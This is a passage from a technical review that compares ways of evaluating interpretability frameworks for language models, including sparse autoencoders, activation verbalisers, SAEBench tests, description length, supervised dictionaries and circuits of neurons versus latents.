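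More training did not always help with such tasks. Scores for identifying a book's period and for naming a method the model might have used on a maths problem rose at first, then fell while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser drops information that contributes little to reconstruction, even if an auditor would want it.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) compares the original reconstructor's score with that of an independent one, and judges each claim separately. The second reconstructor can show whether a description works only for the reconstructor trained with the verbaliser. But it may also score well on false claims if they are informative, so the claims still need to be checked separately.

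### Running the model on activations rebuilt from text

Explained variance does not show whether the model would still predict text well from the rebuilt activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this for a few activations by editing their descriptions and observing what the model did next. When Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words, and rebuilt an activation from each version. They added the scaled difference between the two to the true activation. About half the time, the model ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

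This is evidence that the description captured something the model uses. But any error that the two rebuilt activations share cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Replacing the true activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text is a harder test, and it did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. It worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained on the layer where earlier research had found the model planning its rhymes.

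A small experiment by Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, comes closer to a full perplexity test. Hao trained a similar pair of models to describe the total change that all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct make to the residual stream, then to rebuild that change from the description. On 5,000 new examples, the explained variance was 0.50. The predictions from the rebuilt vectors had a KL divergence of 2.2 nats from the originals, and the most likely next token was the same 29.5 percent of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 0.12, 5.6 nats and 11.9 percent, so predictions improved as reconstruction improved.

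Hao also checked 100 of the descriptions. The prediction about what would come next was plausible in context in 48 of them, and the claims about which tokens the layers had made more or less likely were correct in 48. Both were true of 20 descriptions, while we would expect about 23 if the two were unrelated. In this sample, then, descriptions with plausible predictions were no more likely than the others to be right about what the layers did.

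## How should the three tests be combined?

A framework can do well on one test and badly on another, so choosing between frameworks requires a rule for combining the results. Researchers can take a weighted sum of the scores, set a minimum standard on one test and rank by another, or drop any framework that another beats on all three tests. Setting a minimum standard is usually the easiest rule to defend, because a limit such as "the loss may rise by at most 0.15 nats" has a clear meaning, unlike a weight of 0.3.

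### An invented example

Suppose researchers compare three frameworks for one layer. The model's loss is 2 nats, and zero ablation of the layer raises it to 4. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Framework | Explained variance | Description score | Loss with substitution | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw neurons | 1.00 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| Large sparse dictionary | 0.85 | 0.45 | 2.1 | 0.95 |
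| Small, well-described dictionary | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.6 | 0.70 |

The description score is the average correlation between a concept's true activations and those that a simulator predicts from its description. If it has a weight of w and the other two scores share the rest equally, the weighted sum is

w × description score + (1 − w)/2 × (explained variance + loss recovered)

| Weight on the description score | Raw neurons | Large dictionary | Small dictionary |
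|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 1/3 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.6 reverses the whole ranking. The raw neurons come first when the weight is below 0.25, the large dictionary when it is between 0.25 and about 0.46, and the small dictionary when it is higher.

Equal weights favour the raw neurons, because two-thirds of the total then comes from reconstruction and perplexity, which both measure how closely a framework copies the layer. The raw neurons copy it exactly, so they score 0.67 even without any written descriptions.

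The weighted sum also depends on the baseline used to calculate loss recovered. Suppose the researchers use mean ablation instead of zero ablation, and it raises the loss to only 3 nats. The large dictionary then recovers 90 percent of the loss and the small one 40 percent. With a weight of 0.5 on the description score, the small dictionary scores higher under zero ablation (0.70 to 0.68), but the large one scores higher under mean ablation (0.66 to 0.63). Changing the baseline can therefore reorder the frameworks in the weighted sum, even though it cannot reorder them on the perplexity test alone.

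### Minimums and frontiers

If researchers allow the loss to rise by at most 0.15 nats, which increases perplexity by about 16 percent, the raw neurons and the large dictionary pass, and the large dictionary ranks first because its descriptions are better. If they allow a rise of up to 0.7 nats, the small dictionary ranks first. The limit still affects the result, but researchers can base it on their purpose. For example, they can require the substituted model to perform at least as well as an earlier version of the same model.

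The disadvantage of a minimum is its sharp cutoff. A dictionary that raises the loss by 0.16 nats fails even if its descriptions are perfect, so it makes sense to report which dictionary wins at each of several cutoffs.

The Pareto frontier uses neither weights nor limits. It contains every framework that no other framework beats on all the tests. All three frameworks in the example are on it. A fourth with scores of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.90 would not be, because the large dictionary is better on all three tests. The frontier can rule out frameworks but often leaves several to choose from. It always includes the raw neurons, however bad their descriptions, because no framework can beat their perfect reconstruction.

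Some frameworks on the frontier can never score highest outright on a weighted sum, whatever the weights. Suppose a medium-sized dictionary has an explained variance of 0.64, a description score of 0.60 and a loss recovered of 0.80. It is on the frontier because its description score is higher than the large dictionary's and its loss recovered is higher than the small one's. A weighted average of the other two dictionaries' scores, 40 percent large and 60 percent small, gives 0.64, 0.66 and 0.80. These are at least as good on every test, so for any weights, one of those two dictionaries scores at least as high as the medium one. Yet a researcher who needs a description score of at least 0.55 and a loss recovered of at least 0.75 can use only the medium dictionary.

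*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses two of these rules within individual tests. RAVEL measures whether researchers can change a single fact in the model without changing related facts. Its score averages the success rate for the intended change and a score for leaving the other facts alone. Another test measures whether forcing certain latents to negative values whenever they activate can make the model forget dangerous biology. The researchers keep only the settings that preserve more than 99 percent accuracy on unrelated questions, then report the lowest accuracy on the biology questions among those settings.

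An average can hide a trade-off between its parts. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran RAVEL five times on the same autoencoder. The success rate for the intended change had a standard deviation of 0.019, but the average of that rate and the score for leaving other facts alone had a standard deviation of only 0.001. The second score must have fallen by nearly as much as the success rate rose.

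Karvonen and colleagues chose not to combine SAEBench's eight tests into one score. They argue that users have different priorities, the tests differ in scale and noise, and any weights would be arbitrary.

### Description length

Another approach is to measure everything in bits. The minimum description length principle favours the explanation that takes the fewest bits to send. Bricken and colleagues hoped that the best decomposition would minimise the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but this total did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparse they were. Autoencoders with hundreds of active latents and a low reconstruction error could have a lower total than sparser ones with a higher error. This is probably because correcting a reconstruction error also takes bits, and a dense code can save more bits on corrections than its extra latents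 require.

The researchers therefore used several signals together: their own inspection of the latents, how often the latents fired, the reconstruction error, and artificial data for which they knew the right answer.

Ayonrinde and colleagues offer a version that avoids this problem. They first set a maximum error, measured either by reconstruction or by the model's loss, and then choose the autoencoder with the shortest description among those that meet it. The description length per token is at most about

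L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where L0 is the number of active latents, B is the number of bits needed for each latent's strength, and D is the total number of latents. Identifying one latent out of D takes log₂ D bits.

Their example is an autoencoder for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of which are active on a token, each with a strength encoded in 7 bits. They compare using the autoencoder with sending the 768 original activations and with using a lookup table that has an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens.

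| What is sent | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| Original activations | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| Entry in the lookup table | 1 × (7 + 1,999) | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the lookup table, which is 7 multiplied by 1,999, but their formula adds the two numbers, giving 2,006. The autoencoder has the shortest description with either figure. With the corrected figure, the lookup table also has a shorter description than the original activations, even though nobody could learn anything from it.

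The table does so well because the formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary. This omission is reasonable for an ordinary autoencoder. At 7 bits per number, its 25,000 directions take about 134 million bits. The autoencoder saves 3,971 bits per token compared with the original activations, so the savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens. The lookup table, however, would need more entries than anyone could send.

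Description length can favour simpler concepts than sparsity does. Suppose concepts A and B are each present on 10 percent of tokens. An autoencoder could have one latent for each, or three latents: one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together. The three-latent version always has a lower L0, because only one latent is ever active at a time. If H(p) is the number of bits needed on average to say whether something with probability p has occurred, the description lengths are

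two latents: H(p of A) + H(p of B)

three latents: H(p of A alone) + H(p of B alone) + H(p of both)

| How often A and B occur together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of tokens | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8 percent of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The pair of latents has the shorter description when A and B are independent, as in the first row, but a separate latent for the combination shortens the description when they usually occur together. Sparsity favours the three latents in both cases.

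Description length is still a poor substitute for the understanding test. The formula counts the bits needed to send the latents' values, not the words needed to explain what the latents mean. Shuffling the written descriptions, so that the latent for Arabic script was labelled "academic citations", would not change the description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that turning latents into readable statements is an additional step. They also require that a reader can understand each concept separately, because a short code can be as unreadable as a compressed file.

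Their method also sets a minimum and then ranks, but it ranks by brevity instead of understanding. They have tested it only on images of handwritten digits. To use it on a language model, researchers would need to train many autoencoders with the same error, which takes a lot of compute.

### Comparison with known concepts

Researchers can compare an autoencoder's latents with concepts they already know the model uses, instead of relying on indirect scores. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) does this for a task that earlier researchers had traced through GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence such as "After Mary and John arrived, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The three attributes that matter are the recipient's name, the giver's name, and which name comes first.

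Makelov and colleagues used labels for these attributes to build a supervised dictionary. The direction for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation on prompts where this is true, minus the average on all prompts. Adding three such directions to the overall average reconstructs the activation for any prompt. They computed the directions from 20,000 prompts, then compared them with sparse autoencoders for the same activations. The activations come from attention heads, not MLP neurons.

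The comparison has three parts:

- **Replacement:** they put the rebuilt activations into the model and measured how much of its preference for the right name remained.
- **Editing:** they removed one latent and added another to change one attribute, such as the recipient's name. They then checked whether the model's next token was the same as when they inserted the activation from a prompt with that name.
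- **Interpretation:** they measured how well each latent matched an attribute value, using the F1 score.

An autoencoder with about 100,000 latents could have one for every combination of two names and an order. It could then make any edit in the editing test by swapping a single latent, without having separated the three attributes. To guard against this, the researchers also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced.

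Ordinary ReLU autoencoders trained on the task's prompts did well at replacement but much worse than the supervised dictionary at editing. Two newer types, TopK and gated autoencoders, were competitive with the supervised dictionary, so the result depended on the type of autoencoder. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had concluded that autoencoders fell short of supervised dictionaries. In that preprint, edits using autoencoders trained on general web text often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect. These autoencoders did about as well as task-trained ones whose directions were random and frozen.

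The researchers also found two problems that ordinary scores could miss. One, which they call feature occlusion, appeared in an attention head whose activations contain both the giver's and the recipient's names. The model uses both names, but the directions for recipients are slightly longer. With the best sparsity setting, the autoencoders had a latent with an F1 score of at least 0.5 for 81 to 85 percent of recipients' names, but only 5 to 10 percent of givers'. When the researchers shrank the recipients' directions, the autoencoders found more of the givers' names. Description scores would not reveal this gap, because researchers compute them only for the latents an autoencoder has.

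Feature over-splitting is the opposite problem. The order of the names has only two possible values, but the autoencoders often used ten or more latents for it. Each latent fired on a small group of prompts with no clear shared meaning. Autoencoders with different random starting points or training data split the attribute in similar ways more often than chance would predict, so random variation in training does not fully explain the splitting. Makelov and colleagues showed that, on artificial data with two clusters, an autoencoder with enough randomly chosen latents has a lower training loss than one with a single latent for each cluster, for any sparsity penalty and any amount of data.

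A supervised dictionary is a fair standard only if the researchers chose the right attributes. Makelov and colleagues note that a simple attribute, such as the order of the names, may not be part of the best sparse description of the model's activations. The method also takes considerable work for each task, and their tasks use fixed sentence patterns. Results varied between tasks. On a year-comparison task, swapping two latents gave the same answer as the true edit 90 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for no edit. In a small model trained on children's stories, changing up to eight latents had less effect than using the supervised directions.

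### Do better reconstructions help with practical tasks?

Few tasks have known concepts to compare with. Karvonen and colleagues therefore compared more than 200 autoencoders on a range of tests, to see whether those with better reconstruction and sparsity also did better on the other tests. They trained seven types of autoencoder, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, on the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

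Gains on one test often did not carry over to others. In Gemma-2-2B, at L0 values below 100, BatchTopK autoencoders preserved the model's loss best, and Matryoshka autoencoders came fifth of the seven types. But Matryoshka autoencoders did best on five other tests in the usual range of sparsity. These included RAVEL, feature absorption, and sparse probing, which measures how well a single latent can identify a labelled concept such as a text's language.

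Increasing the number of latents from 4,000 to 65,000 improved some scores and worsened others:

| Measure | Most types of autoencoder | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | better | better |
| Description score | better | better |
| Feature absorption | worse | slightly worse |
| Removing a misleading association | worse | generally better |

Judged only by the first two rows, which correspond to the perplexity and understanding tests, the larger dictionary is always the better choice. But for most types, it was worse at separating related concepts. The best sparsity also varied by task, and Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise.

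The last row of the table uses a test called Spurious Correlation Removal. The researchers train a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. They then delete the latents most closely associated with gender and test the classifier on balanced data. The score is

(accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (best possible accuracy − accuracy before)

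Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, later found that this test is unreliable. Using artificial data with known concepts, he built a perfect autoencoder by hand, with the right directions and exact concept values. The test ranked it below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. When he deleted 500 latents instead of 10, the scores correlated at −0.64 with how closely the autoencoders' directions matched the true ones, so better autoencoders tended to score lower. A related test, Targeted Probe Perturbation, gave lower scores as training went on. Chanin recommends against using either test.

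His findings weaken the evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders, since they concern two of the five tests on which these autoencoders did best. The autoencoders keep their advantage on the other three, which are absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Their advantage may also depend on the model, because they did not do better at removing misleading associations in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this smaller model represents concepts such as professions less clearly.

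Chanin also measured how much the tests agree with one another. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.44 for four very different autoencoders, but only 0.08 for four variants of the Matryoshka design, so the tests ranked those variants almost independently. On many tests, three training runs with different random seeds each produced a different winner.

Low agreement between the tests causes problems for every combining rule. The winner of a weighted sum depends mostly on the weights and on chance. The Pareto frontier excludes few autoencoders. If eight tests ranked four autoencoders independently, an average of 3.95 of the four would be on the frontier, and with three tests the average would still be 2.9. Repeating each test with several training runs would show which differences are large enough to use.

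### Circuits of neurons and circuits of latents

Raw neurons have no reconstruction error, so comparing them with latents requires another measure. Arora and colleagues compared how many of each it takes to explain a model's behaviour on one task. The task was subject–verb agreement, in which Llama 3.1 8B should, for example, prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents". They used 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns to choose the neurons and latents, then tested them on 40 other pairs.

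A circuit here is a small set of units, each at a particular token position. To test one, the researchers keep its units and set all the others to their average activations. If m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs,

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with everything averaged) / (m for the full model − m with everything averaged)

This fraction has the same form as loss recovered with mean ablation, but it measures one choice instead of all text. The researchers also compute it after replacing the circuit's units with their averages and keeping the rest. An ideal circuit scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second.

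About 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both, and circuits of latents were no smaller at the same level of faithfulness. Earlier studies had favoured latents partly because they compared them with the MLP's output instead of its neurons. Arora and colleagues found that circuits built from the output had to be about 100 times as large as those built from neurons. The method for choosing units also mattered. With the most common method, circuits of latents were still somewhat smaller than circuits of neurons, but a newer method closed the gap.

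Because the circuits of neurons and of latents are equally small and faithful, they should be compared by how much of each a person can understand. Counting units is not a fair way to measure this. Arora and colleagues allowed circuits of latents to include an autoencoder's reconstruction error, which counts as one unit but contains everything the autoencoder missed at that point in the model and has no description. Circuits of neurons have no such error units.

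On the other hand, individual latents may be easier to understand. Karvonen and colleagues found that language models could describe latents much better than MLP neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a smaller difference for transcoder latents, mostly at weaker activations.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues' method found 257 neurons that were important for answering a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's top answer in the way its label suggested. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. But this explanation leaves out the other 234 neurons, and the researchers acknowledge that a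 fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

The verb circuits also cover only a narrow task. Preserving a model's loss on ordinary text takes far more neurons, as inneratom-ai's counts for the Gemma 3 models showed.

### Should usefulness decide?

Researchers can avoid choosing weights by using each framework for a real task and seeing which works best. The task then determines which errors matter. If a researcher wants to remove a bias from a classifier, a framework that leaves out rare concepts may be adequate, while one that mixes gender with profession is not. Researchers can also compare each framework on the task with methods that involve no interpretation, which can show whether the framework adds anything.

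Sparse autoencoders have often done badly in these comparisons. Chanin summarises several. Classifiers built on latents did worse than ordinary logistic regression, including when labelled data were scarce or noisy. Changing a model's behaviour through its latents worked less well than prompting it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar problems on a safety-related task. Karvonen and colleagues also say that simpler methods beat autoencoders on several SAEBench tasks.

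The main objection is that success on such tasks is weak evidence of understanding, because people can solve them without understanding the model. Logistic regression can detect a concept without showing how the model uses it, and a prompt can change a model's behaviour without revealing anything about its neurons. Makelov and colleagues note in their preprint that researchers might also be able to control a model with latents that no person can interpret.

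Failure is also weak evidence that a framework provides no understanding. Logistic regression needs labelled examples of a concept that someone has already thought of. A framework might reveal an unexpected concept, or explain why a model makes a particular mistake, and still be worse than logistic regression at detecting familiar concepts.

A task is more informative if success depends on the descriptions. Makelov and colleagues come close to such a task by choosing latents for their edits in two ways. One method picks the latents that bring the activation closest to the target, regardless of their meaning, and the other picks those that best match the attribute. In the 2025 version of their paper, TopK autoencoders were most competitive with the supervised dictionary under the first method, so some of their success did not depend on interpretation.

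A stricter version would give one group of people or language models only the written descriptions and ask which latents to change. A second group would get shuffled descriptions, like those Chen used to check simulators. The difference between the groups' success rates would measure how much the descriptions helped. Arora and colleagues' experiment with the Dallas question lacks this control. They chose the neurons by their descriptions, but they also chose how strongly to change each group of neurons, and they did not report how often groups with the wrong labels would have seemed to work.
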